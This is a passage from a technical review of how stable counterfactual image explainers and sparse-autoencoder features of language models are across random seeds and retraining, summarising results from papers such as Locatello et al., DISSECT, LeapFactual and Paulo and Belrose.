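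The unrelated properties that change depend on the details of the search. The same direction in latent space can add wrinkles to one face and lighten the hair of another, so two searches that start from slightly different codes may change different properties. A large step can also skip the nearest point where the decision flips and end at an image in which the hair has changed too.

When a counterfactual explainer's searches differ between runs, entanglement can spread the difference to other properties. For example, if one search for a smiling face goes slightly further than another, the smile gets a little wider, and if smiling is entangled with age, the person also gets older. Retraining can have a larger effect, because it can change which properties are entangled. Entanglement alone doesn't make a fixed, deterministic explainer vary. If it starts from the same latent code and takes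 the same steps, it returns the same face on every run, apart from rounding.

### Rotating smile and age

Suppose a latent code has two coordinates, s for smile and a for age, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Now define two new coordinates:

u = (s + a)/√2 and v = (a − s)/√2

The axes u and v are the old axes s and a turned by 45 degrees. They are also independent and standard normal, because a round cloud of points looks the same from every angle. A second decoder could turn (u, v) back into (s, a) and then work like the first. It would produce the same faces with the same frequencies, so no collection of photographs, however large, could show which decoder is right. The same holds for any rotation U of any number of coordinates, with z′ = Uz and D′(z′) = D(Uᵀz′).

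One unit along u changes smile and age by 1/√2 each, or about 0.71. Suppose the decision flips when smile rises by 1. With the first decoder, an explainer that moves along a single axis raises smile by 1 and leaves age unchanged. With the second, it can move 1.41 units along u, which also raises age by 1, or 1.41 units backwards along v, which lowers age by 1. The classifier and the photograph are the same in all three cases, but the counterfactual shows the person at the same age, older or younger. Moving along u or v works equally well, so a tiny difference in the starting point could determine whether the person looks older or younger.

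Smaller rotations change age less. At an angle θ, each unit of change in smile also changes age by tan θ units, or 0.18 units at 10 degrees and 0.58 at 30 degrees.

Rotation alone does not change the result of a search that follows the plain gradient in all coordinates at once. In the example, the gradient of smile in the new coordinates is (0.71, −0.71), which is the old smile axis, so both decoders give the same counterfactual. Rotation matters for explainers that change one coordinate at a time, as StylEx's AttFind procedure does, or that penalise the number of coordinates changed. It can also matter when the search uses Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with a latent search that uses Adam.

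Changes other than rotations can also leave the data the same. For example, turning each code by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre twists the cloud without changing its overall shape. Each face would be as frequent as before, but the distances between codes would change, so even a plain gradient search could take a different route.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this argument. For any code with at least two independent coordinates and a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions produce a new code with exactly the same distribution, but nearly every small change to one old coordinate changes all the new ones. The theorem doesn't depend on the round shape of the normal distribution, so it also covers uniform codes, for example.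 A method trained only on unlabelled data can't distinguish the two codes, so any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible dataset, but a particular method may still do well on real photographs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for structure in real data, and that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution.

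### Why a VAE prefers some rotations

Training an ordinary VAE does favor some rotations of the latent space over others, and Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) explain why in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. The ideal VAE objective has the same value for every rotation. But in the usual implementation, the encoder gives each coordinate its own amount of noise and can't represent correlations between the noise in different coordinates. This simplification, which they assume was mainly for computational convenience, breaks the rotational symmetry.

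Their example is a decoder that turns two latent coordinates into three output values:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Noise with variances σ_x² and σ_y² in the code causes an expected squared error of 50σ_x² + 3σ_y² in the output. The KL term penalises precision, and a simplified version of it fixes the product of the two variances. With that product set to 1, the minimum error is about 24.5, which the encoder reaches by encoding x much more precisely than y. After a 45-degree rotation, the error is 30.5σ_x² + 22.5σ_y². The two coordinates now affect the error about equally, so the encoder gains little by encoding one more precisely. The minimum error rises to 52.4, so training tends to undo the rotation.

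The experiments support this, most clearly on simple data. Rolínek and colleagues compared a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on the KL term, with a version whose encoder could represent correlated noise. On artificial data from a linear formula, the β-VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.99 ± 0.01 out of 1, and the other version scored 0.71 ± 0.31. The scores were 0.73 ± 0.16 and 0.42 ± 0.24 on non-linear artificial data, and 0.33 ± 0.15 and 0.12 ± 0.06 on dSprites, a standard set of images of simple shapes. The β-VAE scored higher on all three datasets, but it still left a lot of entanglement on dSprites.

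Nothing determines the order or signs of the latent coordinates, so the third coordinate in one training run may be the seventh in another, with its sign flipped. This is harmless when explaining a single image, but anyone comparing two trained explainers has to match up their coordinates first.

The preference also disappears when two properties affect the image equally. If the error in the example were 10σ_x² + 10σ_y², and the two effects on the output were at right angles, every rotation would give the same error. Where a preference exists, it is for directions that account for a lot of the variation in the pixels, much as in principal component analysis (PCA). These directions may not match anything people have a word for. Turning the head changes far more pixels than smiling does, and an axis that combined the two might serve the VAE's training objective well.

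### How much depends on the seed

To find out what matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They tested six VAE variants designed for disentanglement, each with six strengths of its extra training term, and trained every combination with 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The images were simple, and the researchers knew their true properties, such as shape and position, so they could score how well each model separated those properties.

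The choice of variant explained on average only 37% of the variance in the scores. The variant and the strength setting together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored better than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extension of this work, trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and again concluded that seeds and settings seem to matter more than the choice of method.

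Without labels, it is hard to pick out the disentangled models from a large set of trained ones. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error and other label-free measures, but none reliably predicted disentanglement. They also tried reusing settings that had worked before. With the same dataset and scoring method but a different seed, a setting chosen this way did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time. On a different dataset, this fell to 59.3%, not much better than chance.

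The 41% concerns how entangled the models are, not how consistent explanations are across retraining. Two equally entangled models can give different explanations. Suppose one training run rotates the smile and age axes by 30 degrees and another rotates them by 30 degrees the other way. Both models would get about the same score, but moving along the axis closest to smiling would make people older in one and younger in the other. Two models with different scores can also give the same counterfactual, if it doesn't involve the property that one of them failed to separate. The study also used small models with ten latent coordinates, and it's unclear how far its percentages apply to large image generators.

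### What labels restore

Extra information can rule out the rotated solutions. Suppose each photograph comes with a label that says whether it is a passport photo or a party photo. Smile has a variance of 1 in passport photos and 4 in party photos, while age has a variance of 1 in both, and the two are independent within each group. The rotated coordinates satisfy

Cov(u, v) = ( Var(a) − Var(s) ) / 2

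which is 0 for the passport photos but −1.5 for the party photos. If the model must keep its coordinates independent within each group, it can no longer use u and v. Only the order, sign and scale of the coordinates remain open. A variable like this, which describes the circumstances of an image and not the properties themselves, is an auxiliary variable. It helps only if the properties respond to it differently. Had both variances been 4 in the party photos, the rotation would have gone undetected.

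A model is identifiable if enough data would determine it, up to harmless changes such as reordering its latent variables. Locatello and colleagues point to identifiability results for time-ordered data such as video. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, mention findings for weaker kinds of supervision, such as knowing how many properties differ between two images or having labels for a small part of the training data. They also mention using labels only to choose among trained models, which helps identify the random seeds that produced good models.

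These results are encouraging for explainers but limited. They assume that the model has the right form and fits the data perfectly, and they don't guarantee that training reaches the right solution from every seed. In real photographs, smile and age may also be correlated, which breaks the independence assumption. Direct labels cover only the properties that somebody thought to label. If a skin cancer classifier relies on surgical ink and nobody labelled the ink, the latent space may still mix it with another property.

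### Separate paths for separate concepts

DISSECT, which DifCluE outperformed (see the previous section), relies on the explained model f instead of concept labels. Its generator receives an image, a target probability α and a path number k. As α goes from 0 to 1, the generator produces a series of images to which f assigns an increasing probability of belonging to the target class. Each value of k should raise this probability by changing something different in the image.

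To keep the paths apart, Ghandeharioun and colleagues add a network R, the disentangler, which receives an image before and after a change and predicts which path produced the change. The extra loss is

CE(k, R(x, x̄ₖ)) + CE(k, R(x̄ₖ, x̃ₖ))

Here x̄ₖ is the image after a change along path k, x̃ₖ is the result of changing it back, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when R gives the correct path a high probability. Training adjusts both R and the generator to reduce this loss, so the generator is penalized when two of its paths look alike.

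The main test of DISSECT used a classifier whose reasons were known: it accepted a picture of a coloured object if the object was red or the floor was cyan. EPE, the earlier explainer that DISSECT builds on, offers one path and found only one of the two reasons. A modified EPE with two paths but no disentangler found the same reason twice, while DISSECT found both. Another test used a smile classifier trained on celebrity photographs in which every smiling person had blond hair or bangs. One of DISSECT's paths mostly turned the hair blond and the other mostly added bangs. A separate network correctly identified which path had produced an image 95% of the time, compared with 19% for the modified EPE.

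However, two paths can be easy to tell apart even when they don't each change a single, distinct property. If one path made people smile and look older, and the other made them smile and look younger, R could easily distinguish them. In the experiment with coloured objects, the explainer had to make the classifier reject a picture of a red object on a floor that wasn't cyan. One path turned the object orange and the other turned it violet. Both changed the same property, which the disentangler loss allowed because orange and violet look different.

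Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested neighbour stability by adding random noise to each test image, generating counterfactuals for the noisy copies and comparing them with the counterfactual of the original. The generator takes no random noise, so any difference came from the input. The table gives the mean squared difference between the counterfactual images, where lower is better. SynthDerm is a set of artificial images of skin lesions.

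| Dataset | EPE | EPE with several paths | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.102 |
| SynthDerm | 0.111 | 0.239 | 0.338 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.411 | 0.446 | 0.567 |

The paper lists stability across similar inputs among DISSECT's strengths, but only the results on the coloured objects support this. On the lesions and the faces, DISSECT was the least stable of the three, though it did much better than CSVAE, a VAE-based method whose differences ranged from 2.3 to 23.7.

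A further experiment shows that this stability score can reward failure. It varied the weight of the disentangler loss on the celebrity faces.

| Disentangler weight | Counterfactuals on the intended side of the decision | Detector's accuracy at spotting generated images (50% is chance) | Difference under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 49.3% | 0.446 |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 49.6% | 0.453 |
| 2 (the chosen value) | 99.2% | 49.2% | 0.567 |
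| 10 | 52.1% | 98.3% | 0.414 |
| 100 | 59.8% | 99.7% | 0.180 |

With a weight of 100, the counterfactuals are by far the most stable, but they are obviously fake and produce the intended decision only slightly more often than chance. As with the collapsed GANs, an explainer can score well on consistency because it no longer responds properly to its input.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues report no test of whether DISSECT's explanations stay consistent when it is retrained. Such a test would have to account for the arbitrary numbering of the paths, since the path for blond hair could be number 1 in one run and number 2 in the next. A more serious difficulty is that the user chooses the number of paths. They used two for the celebrity faces, where they had planted exactly two biases. If a classifier relied on four properties and DISSECT had two paths, each training run might find a different pair.

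### Removing the class from the code

LeapFactual addresses entanglement between the class of an image and everything else in it. In an image of a handwritten digit, the class is the digit and the rest is the handwriting. Cao and colleagues call the latent space of an ordinary generator "flattened" because a single code contains both. Changing the code to turn a 9 into a 7 is therefore likely to change the slant and thickness of the strokes too. They call the latent space "structured" if the generator receives the class as a separate input, so that one can change the class and keep the code. But this doesn't provide a gradual transition between classes, and the generator must be retrained for every new classifier.

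LeapFactual connects the two kinds of space by flow matching, which trains a network to carry points from one distribution to another. In each training step, the program takes the code z of a real image and a random point g from a normal distribution, and picks a position between them:

z_t = (1 − t)·g + t·z, with t between 0 and 1

The network v receives z_t, t and the class c that f assigns to the image, and training minimises the average of ‖v(z_t, t, c) − (z − g)‖². The network thus learns which direction to move at each point. Following v from t = 0 to t = 1 turns a random point into a code for an image of class c, and following it backwards turns a code into a random-looking point.

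To explain a 9, LeapFactual follows the flow backwards with the label 9, which ideally removes the information about the digit and keeps the handwriting. Then it follows the flow forwards with the label 7. A single full jump would replace the class completely, so LeapFactual moves back and forth in many small steps and stops once the classifier f returns the target class.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that comes with tools for measuring stroke and shape.

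| | Latent search | Generator with separate class input | LeapFactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals classified as the target digit | 82.8% | 94.2% | 98.7% |
| Average change in stroke thickness | 17.2% | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| Average change in height | 6.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Average change in area | 24.8% | 25.6% | 16.7% |

Stroke thickness is probably the best indicator of entanglement here, because changing one digit into another rarely requires a thicker stroke, whereas a 1 and an 8 naturally differ in area. LeapFactual changes thickness less than half as much as the latent search does, but barely less than the generator with a separate class input.

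The number of moves also affects the explanation. In a test on faces, where the target was smiling or not smiling, 5 moves flipped the decision for 70.6% of the images and 20 moves flipped it for 99.3%. The extra moves also took the counterfactuals further from the originals, from 0.149 to 0.180 on a standard measure of perceptual difference. This measure covers only the total change in an image, so it can't show whether the extra moves changed the mouth, the hair or the lighting.

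An optional last stage keeps changing the image after the classifier's decision has flipped, making it more typical of the target class. Cao and colleagues call the results "reliable" counterfactuals, meaning that the images are realistic, not that another run would reproduce them. They tested this stage on photographs of galaxies with a weak classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, and a strong one, trained on all of it. Without the extra stage, the weak classifier assigned 98% of the counterfactuals to the target class, but the strong one assigned only 47% to it. After 25 extra moves, the strong classifier's figure rose to 82%.

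These images are better for training a new classifier, and adding them to the training data raised accuracy slightly, from 81.1% to 82.4%. They are more doubtful as explanations of the weak classifier. If that classifier relies on a poor criterion, the ordinary counterfactual may reveal this, whereas the extra moves add features of real galaxies that did not affect its decision.

With fixed networks and the same starting code, LeapFactual gives the same result each time, apart from rounding. The flow should also be less sensitive to retraining than an ordinary VAE, because the loss has only one best solution for a given set of codes and labels. If the latent space were only rotated, that solution would rotate with it and give the same counterfactuals. A twisted latent space or imperfect training could still change the counterfactuals.

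Cao and colleagues report averages over five runs on the digits, but not whether individual images receive consistent counterfactuals after retraining. The averages vary little (the success rate is 98.7% ± 0.3), though they could be this stable even if each image received a different counterfactual in every run. Cao and colleagues also name latent entanglement as a subject for future work.

### Keeping the encoder fixed

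*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) avoids one source of variation by using a large pretrained model, such as CLIP, as the encoder and keeping its weights fixed. CLIP learned from images and their captions. The method looks for useful directions among the encoder's codes and moves a code along one of them. As in DifCluE, a diffusion model turns the changed code back into an image, and a second code for the fine detail stays the same.

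If there are labels for properties such as position or brightness, they find the directions with orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates the codes to match the labels as closely as possible. Without labels, they use singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which the codes vary most.

For a linear classifier with weights w, or a linear approximation to some other classifier, one formula gives the move along direction v_k:

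δ = −2 · (w·z) / (w·v_k) · v_k

Adding δ to the code z changes the classifier's score from w·z to −w·z, which reverses the decision. The formula for δ requires no search, so there is no step size or starting point to vary. Each direction gives its own counterfactual, and the user can see several. But the formula works for any direction that affects the score, even slightly. If the score is 1, the move is 4 units long when w·v_k is 0.5 and 200 units long when w·v_k is 0.01. A direction that the classifier hardly uses can therefore still produce a counterfactual, possibly one far outside anything the decoder has learned to generate.

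The rotation problem reappeared in one of the experiments, which used images of a small square that varied in brightness and position on a background that also varied in brightness. SVD found clear directions for the two brightnesses but mixed up the horizontal and vertical positions. Bender and Morik note that there is no unique answer here, because two diagonal directions describe the square's position just as well as a horizontal and a vertical one. SVD can distinguish directions only if the codes vary by different amounts along them. When two amounts are nearly equal, a slightly different sample of images can rotate the pair of directions considerably. The identifiability results suggest that the labelled method would keep horizontal and vertical apart.

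Fixing the directions doesn't guarantee good explanations. Bender and Morik measured how often a counterfactual flipped both the explained model and a separately trained copy of it, which excludes changes that exploit a quirk of one network. For a linear classifier on the square images, the rate was 22.5% with labelled directions and 10% with SVD. For a classifier of blond hair trained from scratch, it was 42%, compared with 92% for SCE, the explainer from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. Bender and Morik describe SCE as slightly better, which seems to understate the gap. On a classifier built directly on CLIP's codes, their method did much better than the three alternatives they tested, reaching 49% against at most 11.5%.

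They report no test of retraining consistency either, although the fixed encoder would simplify one. If the encoder, images and directions stayed the same, only the diffusion decoder would need retraining, along with the linear approximation if the classifier needs one. Generating ten counterfactuals for each of 1,000 faces would take about 14 minutes at the reported speed of 12 per second, compared with nearly six days for SCE on the same kind of hardware. High agreement in such a test would not show whether the directions are disentangled. If CLIP's codes mix blond hair with make-up, every retrained decoder will receive the same mixture, and users may see the same misleading make-up each time.

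## Features extracted from language models by sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each input token into a long vector of numbers, which each layer then updates. These vectors, called activations, contain what the model has computed so far. Researchers often explain an answer by identifying the features an activation contains, such as "this word is French" or "this is a date". Here the generative model is the one being explained, and the list of features can change even though the model stays fixed.

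A single number in an activation usually responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Each feature has a direction, and the directions overlap because there are too many for all of them to be at right angles to each other.

Three features can be represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, as if none were active. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes this as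 the hope behind sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. With h for the activation, c for the sparse code and ĥ for the reconstruction, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard form, which in slightly different notation is

c = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec c + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · S(c)

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer code c that consists mostly of zeros. Each entry of c is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and S(c) penalises codes with many active features, often by adding up their strengths. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because it keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

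To explain a prompt, a researcher runs it through the language model, finds which entries of c are active, and infers each entry's meaning from other texts that activate it.

### Two lists that fit equally well

Suppose a language model has separate directions for French words, dates, pets and wild animals, but the SAE has room for only three features. One training run produces features for French words, dates and animals in general. Another produces features for French words, pets and wild animals, splitting the animal feature in two and leaving none for dates.

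Both lists can fit the activations equally well. Suppose the general animal direction has a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions) of 0.8 with pets and 0.7 with wild animals. It fails to reconstruct 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the squared length of a pet activation and 0.51 for a wild animal, or 0.435 on average if the two are equally common. The second list reconstructs animal activations perfectly but fails to reconstruct nearly all of each date activation. If animals are about 2.3 times as common as dates, the two lists have the same total error.

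Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same language model with different random seeds can learn different features. For example, a sentence about a tiger born on 3 May might activate "animal" and "date" in the first SAE, but only "wild animal" in the second. The training loss has many local minima, and the starting weights affect which one training reaches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the differences they found between seeds to this property of the loss.

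Like latent coordinates, the features have no fixed order, so two lists need matching before anyone can compare them. The usual method gives each feature in one list a different partner in the other, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently. In the example, the cosine similarities might be:

| | French words (run 2) | Pets (run 2) | Wild animals (run 2) |
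|---|---|---|---|
| French words (run 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Dates (run 1) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Animals (run 1) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In the best one-to-one matching, French words pair with French words, animals with pets, and dates with wild animals. The average similarity is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.05)/3 = 0.60. With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three features count as shared, or 67%. If each feature in the second list were matched to its nearest neighbour in the first, the average would be 0.82, because "animals" could match both pets and wild animals.

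One-to-one matching also makes the explanation of the tiger look worse than it is. It pairs "wild animal" with "date", although "wild animal" means almost the same as "animal". But it counts the pair of animals and pets as shared, although a feature for pets won't respond to a tiger.

More training data doesn't remove every ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always appear together, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An SAE might combine them into one feature or divide their contributions in some other way.

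### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched the features twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

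Most features have either a close counterpart in the other SAE or a rather poor one, so the threshold is less arbitrary than it looks. In one pair with a similarity of 0.97, both features respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a pair with a similarity of 0.10, one feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other to small groups of characters inside longer words.

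Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have been missing from all eight. So some features come back in nearly every run, while a large group almost never does.

An average over pairs of runs can't show this difference. In a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose such an average as a general measure of cross-seed agreement:

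Seed-Stability = 1/(K(K − 1)) · Σ over i ≠ j of Align(F_i, F_j)

K is the number of runs, F_i is the set of features found in run i, and Align is any measure of how similar two sets are, such as the share of features matched above a threshold. With that measure, the score would be 42% whether every feature was equally likely to reappear or some always reappeared and others never did. Reporting the share of features that appear in only one run would also help.

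The measure also covers circuits, which are groups of components that together produce some behaviour of the model. Circuits of attention heads are easy to compare because the language model is fixed and the heads are the same each time, but SAE features have to be matched first. Even if each feature has an 80% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, a circuit of ten features has only an 11% chance of reappearing complete.

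Paulo and Belrose also found that the shared fraction was smaller for longer feature lists and for SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once, and larger after longer training. On GPT-2, two designs that use a sparsity penalty, the standard ReLU SAE and the gated SAE, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. This fits earlier studies of GPT-2 that found more than 90% of features in common, since those used ReLU SAEs with shorter lists.

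### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency across runs whenever they evaluate an SAE. Much of the effort of interpreting thousands of features is wasted if the next SAE has different ones. People who steer a model or make it forget something by changing a feature also assume that the feature is stable. One objection is that a list of features can be useful without being the only correct one. Song and colleagues reply that a useful list has more scientific value if those features are demonstrably stable. This seems right for claims about what a model contains, but someone who only wants to steer a model can test whether the steering works, regardless of which features training with another seed would produce.

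Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/d) · max over one-to-one matchings of Σ |cos(a_i, a′_j)|

Here A and A′ are the lists from two runs, d is the number of features in each, and a_i and a′_j are decoder directions. This is the same average as in the animal example, except that it ignores the sign of the cosine. On Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and 500 million tokens, TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. TopK and its variant BatchTopK scored highest of the seven designs compared.

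This appears to be the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found, since the agreement is high and TopK does well. The choice of measure explains part of the difference, because an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features are the same, but it can't explain all of it. When Song and colleagues compared two runs in detail, 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which suggests that the shared fraction would also be well above 42%, even if their test uses only decoder directions.

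Training length doesn't explain the gap either, because Paulo and Belrose used sixteen times as many tokens, which should have increased agreement. But Song and colleagues used lists half as long and studied a different part of the network. They also tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so the 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what an ordinary SAE gives. Neither result shows which design is more stable in general.

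Common features are more consistent than rare ones in these experiments. The table shows the average similarity of matched TopK features by how often they are active.

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

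Paulo and Belrose's results are less clear-cut. The features that fired most often were shared by all nine of their SAEs, but many features found in only one SAE also fired quite often. If rare features are indeed the least stable, this is a problem for safety work. Some researchers hoped that a complete list of features would let them check, for example, that a model will never lie. A feature for deception might be active on very few tokens, and an auditor who didn't find one couldn't tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE missed it because of its random seed.

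Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect TopK SAEs to be consistent. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active features, and different codes always give different activations. Given enough suitable examples, their lists of features must be the same apart from order and scale. The theorem guarantees this with k·C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. For 16,384 features, even with k = 2, that is about 36 quadrillion examples, while the experiment used 500 million tokens.

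Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a synthetic test with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered the features with a score of 0.97 from 50,000 examples, although the formula requires about 940,000. A standard SAE scored 0.63, but it may have recovered very little, since by a rough calculation even two random lists of features would score about 0.6 in so few dimensions. Chance agreement is much lower in real activations, which have hundreds of dimensions.

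A low reconstruction error doesn't show that two SAEs have learned the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features in a BatchTopK SAE matched the reference by the strict test that Paulo and Belrose used. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

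These figures concern the amount of data, and they may overstate how well independent runs would agree. Ghosh and colleagues give three pairs of matched features as examples, and in two of them the features have the same index number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 features in each SAE, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose noticed a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed. The shared seed had probably helped another team match features across layers.

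### Artefacts or a sample of real features

Features may be unstable because the language model has far more of them than the SAE has room for, so each run finds a different sample. In that case the unstable features are real, but each run's list is incomplete. Alternatively, the unstable features may be artefacts that help one SAE reduce its loss but don't correspond to anything the language model uses.

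The best evidence for sampling is that many unstable features make sense. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from example texts, and scored each description by how well it predicted when the feature would be active. Stable features scored higher on average, but many features found in only one SAE also scored well. The feature for country names in court citations scored 0.865, above the average of 0.72. However, a feature such as "pets born in May" would also be easy to describe, and its description could predict when it is active even if the language model has no single feature of that kind.

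Both processes can lower the agreement between runs, as synthetic data with known features shows. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs in two situations:

| Features in the SAE | True features | Similarity to the true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The SAE in the first row has twice as many features as needed. It recovers the true features almost perfectly, but the extra ones can be used in several acceptable ways, which vary between runs. The SAE in the second row has far too few features, so each run can learn a different selection of the true ones, many of them imperfectly. The last column alone doesn't show whether an SAE has too many features or too few.

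Two findings by Paulo and Belrose count against the simplest sampling explanation, in which each run draws at random from a fixed pool of real features. First, SAEs with more features should cover more of the pool and so overlap more between runs, but they overlapped less. Sampling could still explain this if larger SAEs also split features more finely, so that the pool grows with the SAE. Second, the number of features found in only one SAE fell as they added seeds, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Nine seeds give only weak evidence about what a hundred would show, but a pool that could explain this result would have to be much larger than the number of features in one SAE.

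*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers an explanation between these two. It proposes that groups of unstable features lie in a small shared subspace, such as a plane. Every run finds this subspace, but the feature directions within it depend on the seed. This resembles the rotation of the smile and age directions in image models. Sparsity normally prevents such rotations because rotating the directions makes more features active. But if twenty features lie in one plane, any activation in the plane can be reconstructed from only two directions, and many sets of directions work about equally well.

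A synthetic experiment tested whether this could produce the observed pattern. It used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general positions and 20 in a single plane. Across seeds, the SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly but not the 20, although the features they learned for the plane covered similar subspaces from run to run. Grouping examples in which only one unstable feature was active recovered some of the 20 true directions. The unstable features were partly real in this case, because the plane and its 20 features existed, but the directions the SAEs learned for them were arbitrary.

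The paper also studied trained SAEs. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, the unstable features in these SAEs contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and they cluster in subspaces that different runs reproduce. If this holds widely, many unstable features are better described as a group than one at a time. An explanation could report that the activation has a large component in a certain subspace, without naming the individual features. Such an explanation would be less vivid but more likely to still hold after retraining.

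To test whether an unstable feature is real, a researcher can change it and observe how the language model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether other behaviours stay the same. The last check matters most here because removing an arbitrary direction from a real subspace will probably change the model's output too, but it should affect several concepts at once, while removing a real feature should affect mainly one.

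### Retraining the list and the selector separately

Even with a fixed list of features, the second step of an explanation, choosing which features to show, can also vary. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, retrained the two steps separately. The model they explained is a transformer, though not a language model, that predicts from 48 hours of intensive-care records whether a patient will die in hospital. The SAE learns 1,280 concepts, each with weights on clinical variables (such as lactate or blood pressure) and periods when it is active. A separately trained selector then picks the 64 concepts that matter most for a patient's prediction.

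They first trained both steps with three seeds. In 77% of the matched pairs, the two concepts shared at least two of their three main variables, and the average cosine similarity of their decoder weights was 0.724. For random pairs, the corresponding figures were 1.2% and 0.034. The cosine similarity compares weights on variables, not directions in activation space, so it can't be compared with Song and colleagues' 0.80.

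The separate tests used five seeds each.

| What they retrained | Measure | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of concepts | Pairs sharing at least two of three main variables | 82.4% | 0.8% |
| List of concepts | Cosine similarity of decoder weights | 0.735 | 0.029 |
| List of concepts | Correlation of responses across patients | 0.361 | 0.083 |
| Selector only | Overlap of the 64 selected concepts (Jaccard index) | 0.708 | 0.026 |
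| Selector only | Rank correlation of the concepts' importance | 0.870 | about 0 |

The Jaccard index divides the number of concepts that two selections share by the number that appear in either. A value of 0.708 means that two selections of 64 concepts share about 53. With a fixed list of concepts, a patient's explanation therefore changes only moderately when the selector is run with a new seed.

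The correlation of 0.361 is more worrying because it means that matched concepts often respond to different patients, even though they involve similar variables. Two runs might both contain a concept for high lactate and vasopressor drugs, but only one might show it for a given patient. Yeo and colleagues describe the concepts as reproducible, which is fair for the dictionary as a whole, but the evidence is weaker for an individual patient's explanation. When they retrained both steps, a score for how well one run's ranking recovered the other's top 64 was 0.401 out of 1, against 0.074 by chance. This score and the Jaccard index are different measures, but the contrast between them suggests that most of the change in a patient's explanation comes from the list.

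### Constraints that stabilise the list

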